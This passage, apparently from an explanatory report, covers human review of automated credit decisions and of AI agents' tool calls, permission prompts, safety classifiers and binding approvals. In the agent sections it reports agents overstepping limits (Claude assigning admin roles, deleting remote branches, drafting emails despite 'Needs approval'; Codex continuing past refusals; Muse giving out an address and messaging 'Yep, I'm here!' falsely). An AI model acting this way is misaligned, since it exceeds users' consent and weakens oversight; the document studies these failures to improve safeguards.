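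Not everyone accepts the finding on prices. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reports that Federal Reserve economists found Black and Hispanic borrowers paying rates only 2 to 3 basis points higher than white borrowers. These borrowers also paid fewer *points*, which are optional upfront fees that lower the rate, and this offset the difference. An auditor who checks only interest rates can therefore make the same mistake as one who checks only approvals. The offset doesn't show whether minority borrowers preferred to pay fewer points or lenders offered them different combinations of rates and points.

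More recently, Coots and colleagues analysed 79,251 three-year personal loans that the online platform made in 2019. Every borrower had been approved, so any unfairness in this sample must lie in the loan terms. They tested for it by comparing profits across groups. If a lender's prices match risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return, even if one group defaults more often.

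Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women were paying too much and Black borrowers too little. The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, but that can't explain these differences, because its return targets for men and Black borrowers were among the highest.

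To find the cause, Coots and colleagues trained their own risk model on the same information the platform used, without race or gender. Their model overestimated women's risk of default and significantly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform withheld its actual scores, so the cause is less certain than the difference in profits. The platform had also only estimated each borrower's gender and race, using names and locations.

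A loan officer reading one woman's file could not have seen this error, because a difference of less than one percentage point shows up only across thousands of loans. Adding race and gender to the risk model would fix it, but Coots and colleagues say that this would violate US fair-lending law.

### Credit limits on the Apple Card

In November 2019, a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times the limit offered to his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference or review the limit. Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, made cardholders wait six months before they could seek an increase.

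The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) largely clears the bank of discrimination. The department used regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one partner was named on the mortgage.

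This finding is better evidence of how the bank treated women as a group than of whether any particular limit was right. After the complaints, the bank reviewed the limits of the entrepreneur's wife and the wife of an Apple co-founder who had made a similar complaint, and within days it raised both to match their husbands'. Either the original limits were too low or the bank gave in to bad publicity, but in both cases it was apparently willing to accept far higher limits once someone looked. It also scrapped the six-month wait.

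An analysis like the department's could also miss the kind of error that Coots and colleagues found. If a model doesn't use gender, a regression that adjusts for all the model's inputs will correctly show that gender has no effect of its own, even if the model generally overestimates women's risk.

### Letting lenders change the number

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested what happens when lenders can easily adjust a model's recommended credit limit. The lenders were businesses that sold goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the buyer pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a credit-scoring service that used a neural network to predict whether a customer would pay on time. To set its recommended limit, the service calculated the most a lender could safely extend to a customer with a perfect score, then reduced that figure according to the customer's actual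 score.

*Machine + Man* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up in more detail. The service had previously shown the limit as a single number that lenders could not change in the system. Many employers restricted how far their staff could depart from it. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the 428 lenders a slider, which started at the model's limit and could move in either direction. The instructions told lenders to use it if they had information about the customer that the model lacked.

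Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations than the others. They shifted credit towards customers the model considered riskier, without lending more in total. Even so, the credit risk of their portfolios fell more than that of the other lenders' portfolios, and their sales orders grew more.

In the 2019 version, the fall in risk came mainly from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. For other private firms and for public companies, lenders with and without the slider did about equally well. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider took on more credit risk but won more orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have been weighing sales against risk, whereas the model predicted only repayment. The model's objective left out sales, much as the reward in the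 earlier example left out *y*, but the slider let people take sales into account.

Trade credit of this kind carries no interest, so these results don't show that officers should adjust interest rates. The experiment covered only three months after the slider appeared. The service didn't record how lenders moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent.

Other studies find that people can improve on a model's recommendation under some conditions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined small-business loans and found that officers added more profit when a decision drew on more "soft" information, such as an impression of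 the owner that is hard to turn into data. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

### The case for automatic prices

Lenders have good reasons not to let staff change every price. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans assessed by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones.

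This seems to conflict with the slider experiment, where people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess. The results probably differ because a supplier may have dealt with a customer for years, whereas someone assessing a car loan mostly sees the same file as the algorithm. As at Minab, another reviewer is most useful when they have fresh evidence.

Consistency is the other main argument. An automatic system charges two people with identical files the same rate on the same day, while an officer with discretion may give a discount to whoever haggles hardest or seems most familiar. This kind of discretion was the original concern of US fair-lending law. In the Apple Card report, the New York State Department of Financial Services says its recent examinations of other lenders found staff with too much discretion over applications. When an automatic price is wrong, the lender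 can also correct one model instead of retraining hundreds of officers.

Checking every price may also cost more than it saves. If a check takes ten minutes and staff time costs €40 an hour, each check costs €6.67. If one loan in 500 contains an error as large as Ben's, the average overpayment is about €2 per loan (€1,023 / 500). But the chance of a real error is much higher than one in 500 when a borrower notices that the lender has the wrong salary on file. So although the case for automatic pricing is a good argument against letting officers set rates as they like, it gives little reason to stop Ben from asking someone to check his rate.

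### European law: the score, the grant and the price

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. Where it allows them, people usually have the right to human intervention. Credit agencies used to have the easy answer that they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that answer in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An employee's signature at the lender therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22. The EDPS similarly advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting on its own when operators rely heavily on its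 recommendations.

The ruling does not settle whether a high price counts as an automated decision. Article 22 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the SCHUFA case concerned a refusal. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that personalised prices could qualify if they are so high that they effectively shut someone out. Ben's 14% is expensive, but he still got the loan, so his price might not qualify.

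A second ruling, from February 2025, concerned explanations of automated credit checks. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data to reach its result. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

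If Ben learned from an explanation of this kind that a higher salary would have given him a much better score, he might realise that the lender had his salary wrong. But the right to this explanation applies only to automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so he would first have to show that it covers the decision on his loan.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, is more specific. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) notes that member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, if a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, that person has the right to human intervention, which means that they can:

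- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- give the lender their own point of view;
- ask the lender to review the assessment and "the decision on the granting of the credit".

The article doesn't mention the interest rate. A court might decide that a decision to grant credit includes the loan's terms. But the right appears in an article about whether the borrower can repay, and its wording fits a yes or no more naturally than a price.

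The right may still help some people who are unhappy with their rate. It doesn't depend on a refusal, so Ben can use it even though the lender approved him. If the reviewer finds that the lender has the wrong salary for him, correcting the assessment should improve his score, and the lender may then offer a lower rate. But Article 18 doesn't require the lender to recalculate the price. The right is even less useful to a borrower whose assessment is correct but whose lender adds a large profit margin for risky customers, because the reviewer will find nothing to correct.

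For prices, the European Union mainly requires disclosure. Article 13 of the directive requires lenders to tell consumers clearly when an offer is personalised using automated processing of their data. It doesn't require them to say how much the personalisation added to the price, or to have a person review the price. Since lenders commonly base rates on individual scores, Ben may find the same statement on every offer he gets, which would not help him choose between them. The directive also requires member states to prevent excessive borrowing costs, for example with caps, which limit Ben's rate without anyone looking at his case.

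The directive is stricter about raising limits. Its preamble says member states should prohibit lenders from increasing a credit card limit unless the customer asks for it. If the lender and customer agree to increase the total credit significantly, Article 18 requires the lender to assess the customer again with updated information. These rules protect people from taking on too much debt, so they do little for someone whose limit is too low.

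The AI Act also classifies credit scoring as high-risk, but the general oversight duties in Article 14 won't require anyone to check the rate on a particular loan.

### US law: reasons for refusals and notices about prices

US federal law relies on notices instead of a general right to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that takes *adverse action* against an applicant must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Refusing a loan is adverse action. Cutting one customer's credit limit is too, with exceptions such as a cut made because the customer has fallen behind on that account.

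Lenders often don't have to explain why they charge a higher rate. If Ben asks for a loan at 8% and accepts the lender's offer of 14%, the rules treat the offer as a counteroffer and give him no right to reasons. The New York regulator noted that federal law required the Apple Card's bank to explain denials, but not the amount and terms of the credit it granted.

A second notice partly fills this gap. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit report to set a price must send a *risk-based pricing notice* to borrowers who get materially worse terms than a substantial share of its other customers. One permitted method is to find the score that about 40% of customers exceed and notify everyone below it. The notice includes the borrower's credit score, the main factors that lowered it, and an invitation to check the credit report for errors. Alternatively, the lender can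 give all applicants information about their scores.

For an ordinary credit card, the duty to send this notice depends on the interest rate for purchases. Someone who gets the best rate but a tiny limit, as could have happened with the Apple Card, need not receive one.

Both duties come from acts of Congress, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes most of the detailed rules, can't abolish them alone. It has more room to change how it enforces the ban on discrimination. Coots and colleagues (2025) describe US law as prohibiting some neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, unless differences in creditworthiness justify them. In November 2025, the bureau proposed to stop recognising claims against such practices under ECOA.

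Without claims of this kind, a pricing error like the one Coots and colleagues found would be hard to challenge under that act, because the platform didn't intend to overcharge women. Notices would not reveal the error either. A woman who received one could check her credit report, find every entry correct, and still be paying too much because the model overestimates risk for women in general.

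## AI agents: approving an action while the agent fills in the details

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent may state only a goal and leave every smaller choice to the software, whereas a loan applicant at least says how much money they want.

As Luo and Leon-Garcia explain in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an agent acts through *tools*, which are functions for jobs such as searching files or sending email. Each *tool call* consists of an operation's name and its arguments. The agent makes a call, reads the result and decides what to call next, repeating this until it considers the task finished.

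A *permission prompt* interrupts this loop just before a call takes effect. The software shows the user the proposed call, or a description of it, and waits for a yes or no. By then the agent has already set every argument in the call.

Agents don't usually ask for approval before every tool call. The AI company Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that its coding agent, Claude Code, can run a fixed list of operations freely, such as reading and searching files, because they can't change anything. This sensibly spares users from approving each search, but a harmless search can still determine what the agent later sends, deletes or publishes.

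### Sending a contract to Dana

Suppose a user types "send the contract to Dana". The agent searches the user's files, finds three versions and picks the most recently edited one, which is an internal draft with notes on how far the company would lower its price. It finds Dana's address in the contacts. Two other people were copied on the last exchange with Dana, so the agent copies them again. The agent's call to the email program doesn't specify whether to use the user's work or personal account, so the program uses its default, the personal one. The call doesn't specify a time either, so the email will go out immediately, at 11:40 pm.

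A short approval prompt typically reads something like "Send an email to Dana Okafor?" A more detailed one shows the full tool call, as coding agents often do with commands.

| Choice | What set it | Does the short prompt show it? | Does the full call show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | The user's request and the contacts list | Yes | Yes |
| File version | The agent, after a search | No | Only the file's name |
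| Copied recipients | The agent, from an old email | No | Yes |
| Sending account | The email program's default | No | No |
| Time | The email program's default | No | No |

The user reads the short prompt, sees the right Dana and approves. Their approval scope is one variable out of five.

The full call is much better, but it doesn't show the account or the time, because the agent didn't supply them. A prompt can print only the arguments in the call, so it can't show the defaults used for missing ones. The file name doesn't help much either, unless the user remembers what is in "contract_v4.docx".

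### When the prompt names the operation but not its values

Permission settings often distinguish between operations but not between the values an operation might use. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, someone who has connected a Gmail account can set a permission, such as the one for creating drafts, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". None of these settings distinguishes an email to a colleague from one to a competitor.

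A few systems do take account of the values the agent fills in. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. An agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that the agent could otherwise change its own configuration, including its permissions. Submitting a workflow always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

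Whether the agent needs approval to write a file therefore depends on where the file is. This protects the agent's configuration, but the agent can still overwrite the wrong data file in a permitted folder without asking for approval.

When a prompt does show values, users may look at only some of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 32% said they check the file named in a request, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. The next section covers the remedy of displaying the whole call, which lets users review it but doesn't ensure that they do.

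### When one approval covers later calls

Many prompts let the user approve future calls as well as the current one. As Salerno and colleagues note, two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, distinguish between approving a request once and granting broader permission for a session or longer. A user who grants the broader permission has seen the values in the first call but not those in later calls. If the user in the example chooses "always allow emails to Dana", the agent could send Dana another customer's contract next week without asking.

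Some reusable approvals are far broader than they look. A Claude Code user can write a rule that allows every command starting with "python". Python runs whatever code the agent gives it, so the rule also lets the agent delete files and send data to a stranger, even though it names only one program.

Rules like this are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command by June 2026. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5% and practically equivalent rules, such as the Python one, at another 43%. 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

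An approval can also remain in effect after the user has forgotten it. Michael and Roesner found that once they had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't withdraw the permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove it permanently were to uninstall the app or use the operating system's own controls, if there were any.

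Companies can choose which approvals to make reusable. When Meta's agent Muse shops for a user, Meta says each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). But Muse did let users give standing permission for messages on Facebook Marketplace, with consequences described below.

### When people approve a plan before its steps exist

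An agent may also present a plan for approval before it starts work. For the contract, the plan might be to find the latest version, email it to Dana and update the client's record. The user can see that the agent will send a file, but no one knows which file yet because the agent hasn't searched the folder. A more detailed approval prompt can't solve this, because the agent sets these details only after the user approves.

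Sometimes the user's only approval is the request itself. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a web browser on a remote computer, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set its permissions or approve its individual actions. It accessed Gmail without asking for approval, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had to ask first.

Broad permission given at the start can have similar effects. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another practitioner said that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Neither agent necessarily exceeded its permissions. Each user had a narrower task in mind than the permissions allowed, and nothing in the software recorded the difference.

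### What approval rates measure

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported 97%. It didn't explain the difference, which may come from how it counted.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Suppose a user refuses 30 of 1,000 requests. The user may have caught every unacceptable request, if there were exactly 30, or fewer than one in seven, if there were about 220. Only a very poor agent would make that many bad requests, but the approval rate alone can't rule it out. Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

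It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge. However, a user may reject a plan to get a better version of it, which is rarely a reason to refuse a command.

A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence of careless approval. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

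These testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people may well do better with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic reviewer that it sells as part of its product. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would miss most of them.

The dangerous text was on the screen, so the problem was how carefully the user reviewed it rather than how much the prompt showed. Adding more values to a partial-approval prompt may therefore help little if the user has already clicked through fifty prompts that day.

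Users describe themselves as somewhat more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers, some of them from the researchers' professional networks, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

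### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced Claude Code users let the agent approve its own actions more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often, as quoted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%.

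This could mean that people come to trust the agent. But the February report, reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), acknowledges that some users may simply have been configuring the product to suit preferences they already had. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* confirms for file writes and shell commands.

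These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, as defined earlier. Whether that is adequate depends on how quickly an action takes effect. A user watching an agent rewrite a program for 40 minutes can stop it after the first bad edit and undo the damage, but a user watching it email the wrong contract to Dana can stop it only after Dana has the contract.

### A model in the approver's place

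Many Claude Code users no longer see most of these prompts. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a *classifier*, checks the agent's riskier calls and blocks any it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user.

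No human has reviewed the values that the classifier lets through, but the classifier has checked them, and its instructions address partial approval. Anthropic writes that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise".

In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the 143 that testers refused. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

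Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

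In two of Anthropic's examples, the classifier caught one bad detail in Claude's action. In the first, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the second, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Both tasks were legitimate, and the harm would have come from the role and the destination Claude chose.

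The classifier is worse at judging how far a user's consent extends. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. For example, when a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

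The classifier probably wouldn't help much with the contract. The March version received the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results of those calls, because text in a file might contain instructions that could mislead it. It would receive the user's request to send Dana a contract and the agent's call to send Dana "contract_v4.docx", but not the two other versions or the notes on price. It might flag the extra recipients, whom the user never mentioned. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about code repositories and the places where data may go, but this doesn't identify which of the three contracts the user meant.

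Anthropic itself still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### Asking for a missing value or guessing it

An agent that is missing a detail can ask the user for it instead of choosing one itself. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. Claude listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job might not have been the one the user meant, and it could have belonged to someone else. Asking the user which job to cancel would have removed the doubt.

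AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that, in Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. The study covered sessions from October 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic has since replaced the models involved, so current ones may ask more or less often.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often Claude guesses. Suppose 100 requests each leave out a necessary value. The agent asks for it in 20 cases, and the user interrupts in 10 others. The agent asks twice as often as the user interrupts, but it still guesses the value in 80 cases, and the user doesn't stop it in 70 of those.

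To find out how well an agent handles missing values, a tester would have to remove a known value from each of many requests and count how often the agent asks, guesses correctly and guesses wrongly. The tester would also need complete requests, to see how often the agent asks for something it already has. An agent that asked about everything would never guess wrongly, but its users would soon start clicking through its questions as they do with approval prompts. If a user asks Claude to cancel their job on the cluster and has only one running, for instance, Claude should cancel it without asking which one.

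An agent also has to notice that there is a choice to ask about. If it finds three files called "contract", it has a fairly obvious reason to ask which one the user means. The choice of sending account is harder to notice, because the email program accepts a call that doesn't specify an account and reports success. The agent may never learn that the user has two accounts, so better judgement about when to ask wouldn't necessarily stop it from using the wrong one.

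### A stranger at the door and other harmful details

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, asked Meta's Muse to help him sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse made a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address. The buyer turned up late at night. Robb was out and didn't know about the visit, but Muse messaged the buyer from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!"

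Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones that Robb had given it. Later reporting points to the second explanation. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, but he expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that his permission covered a reply template containing the address.

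Robb had authorised the agent to reply to buyers. The harmful details were the pickup time and the decision to give this buyer the address. Robb had supplied the address himself, and it would have been acceptable in a message he had seen and sent when he was at home.

Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". This may well be true, but it shows the problem with treating permission for an operation as consent to everything the operation can do. According to SiliconANGLE, a Meta tool called Sentinel monitors what leaves Muse's virtual computer and checks whether an existing policy authorises it. A check like this can confirm that Robb allowed replies, but not that he wanted a visitor that night. Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer.

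The harm was small. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, and he and Robb later made amends. But Muse could have sent the same message to someone dangerous without further permission.

Anthropic's internal log contains a similar case from software development. Claude deleted *branches*, separate lines of work on a program, after misinterpreting an instruction. In the version that Anthropic adapted as an example, the user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude lists the branches on the remote server, selects some by matching their names and issues a command to delete them. The request didn't specify a location, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Colleagues may also depend on the remote branches. Anthropic gives few details of the original incident, but it had little reason to invent a mistake that would embarrass it.

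### When the agent goes past a refusal

These cases differ from ones in which an agent ignores what the user has explicitly said. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. Codex then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals and ignored instructions.

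This is one user's recollection, and continuing after a refusal isn't always disobedience. A user who won't let an agent read a password file may be glad when it finds a way to do the task without the password, or may have meant that the agent shouldn't do anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

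Michael and Roesner observed a clearer conflict with a user's stated wishes. They set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked it to write an email. Claude created the draft without asking, and a browser log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't very reliable. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

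An unwanted draft does little damage, since the user can delete it before anyone else reads it. Showing more arguments in the approval prompt would not have helped here, because no prompt appeared. At the time, the only way to be sure Claude would not create a draft unasked was to block it from creating drafts at all.

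## Showing the whole decision and tying approval to it

A *binding approval* is valid only for the exact values shown to the approver. It takes four steps:

1. The software that prepares the decision lists every variable with its value, including values that came from rules and defaults.
2. The person sees the list and accepts or rejects it.
3. The software ties the acceptance to that exact list.
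4. Just before the decision takes effect, the program that carries it out compares the values it is about to use with the list. If any of them differ, the approval is void and the program has to ask again.

In the supplier example, the manager would see the supplier's name, the amount of 4,310 euros, the payment date and the full account number. If a fraudster changed the account number after the manager clicked "approve", the payment program would not send the money. If the account number was wrong from the start, the manager would at least have a chance to notice.

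### How a hash and a signature do the tying

The payment program could use cryptography to check the payment against the list. This is safer than comparing the payment with a stored copy of the list, because someone who can alter the payment may be able to alter the copy too.

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a record of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two records with the same hash. Adding up the digits would not achieve this, because 4,310 and 3,410 both add up to 8.

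A hash doesn't show who approved the record, since anyone can compute one. The manager's device therefore adds a *digital signature*, which it calculates from the hash and a secret key. The payment program has a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. It computes the hash of the payment it is about to make and checks the signature against that hash. If someone has changed the amount from 4,310 euros to 43,100, the check fails.

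This still lets software make the same payment twice, because the values match both times. The list also needs a unique number that the program accepts only once, and an expiry time so nobody can use a forgotten approval months later.

### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

Anyone in the EU who has confirmed an online purchase in a banking app has probably given an approval tied to the details of the payment. EU law generally requires *strong customer authentication* for electronic payments, which means at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, explains that for remote payments the authentication must also link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee, which is called *dynamic linking*.

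Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, under the heading *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The bank must also generate an authentication code specific to both, and any change to either "results in the invalidation of the authentication code". Throughout the process, the bank must ensure the integrity of the information it shows the payer.

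Dynamic linking covers only two variables, leaving out the payment date, the account the money comes from and what the payer is buying. The code is still valid if a shop sends the wrong size of shoe. The same regulation (as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website) also exempts some payments from strong customer authentication, depending on their risk, amount, recurrence and channel.

For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees, but not to the amount each payee gets. Suppose a manager approves a batch of 10,000 euros, with 1,000 for a cleaning firm and 9,000 for a builder. If someone swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so the batch rule doesn't require the code to fail. A careful bank would tie the code to each amount anyway.

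A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) is due to replace much of the current law. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept dynamic linking. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still has to vote, so the PSR isn't law yet. *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, says that most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. *Ue*, by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, gives 18 to 21 months from publication. On either timetable, the existing rules will probably apply until at least mid-2028.

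The PSR would also treat a transaction that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised, according to the law firm Linklaters in *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*. The Commission's proposal extended *verification of payee* to all credit transfers. The bank compares the payee's name with the name on the account, which helps when a payer recognises a supplier's name but not its account number.

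A valid code wouldn't settle every dispute. Berryman explains in *The monitoring you have to prove* (2026) that a card issuer would have to refund a payment if it couldn't show the customer that its fraud monitoring had run, even if the customer had passed the authentication check. This is sensible, because the code shows that someone approved an amount and a payee, but a fraudster may have deceived them into doing so.

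### What you see is what you sign

The screen should show exactly the data that the signature covers, a goal engineers call *what you see is what you sign*. This is difficult because the device signs a string of data, while the person reads a picture that software has made from it.

Binding an approval to a record protects people against changes made after approval, but it doesn't help if the display was incomplete or wrong. Suppose a payment record has four fields and the screen leaves out the account number. The signature is valid for all four, so the company can prove that the manager approved an account number the manager never saw. Or suppose a hacked screen shows 4,310 euros while the record contains 43,100. Every later check succeeds, because nobody changes the record after the manager signs it.

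In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its staff approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented.

People have often approved cryptocurrency transactions that their wallets displayed as unreadable code, a practice known as *blind signing*. Since the theft, wallet makers have promoted *clear signing*, which shows the transaction in ordinary language. The wallet maker Ledger proposed one standard for this, ERC-7730, in 2024. An application's developers publish a file that describes its operations, which the wallet uses to turn code into labelled fields such as amount, currency and recipient. An older standard, EIP-712, gives names to the fields in the signed data itself.

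These standards make it much easier to notice a wrong value. But whoever writes the description file decides which fields the wallet shows, and could leave out an important one by mistake or on purpose. The wallet also needs to get the file from a source that an attacker can't alter. A separate signing device with its own screen adds protection, because an attacker who controls the user's laptop doesn't automatically control what the device displays.

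### Exact purchases and conditions in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies binding approval to purchases by AI agents. AP2's developers plan to continue standardising it in working groups of FIDO, an industry body known for its login standards.

Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. After the agent has assembled a purchase, the merchant signs a description of it, called the checkout. The agent sends the details to a *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved, where the user approves them. This produces two signed documents:

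- The *checkout mandate* shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items.
- The *payment mandate* shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for this checkout.

Both contain the checkout's hash. If the agent swaps in another item, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the purchase. This covers far more than dynamic linking, because it ties the approval to everything in the merchant's description as well as the amount and payee.

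AP2 also lets the user approve conditions and leave before the agent has found anything to buy:

| | Exact purchase | Purchase within conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A finished checkout | Conditions that a later checkout must meet |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant checks | The signature and the hash | The signatures, the hash and every condition on the checkout |
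| What the user may not have seen | Anything missing from the checkout or the display | Also every value that the conditions leave open |

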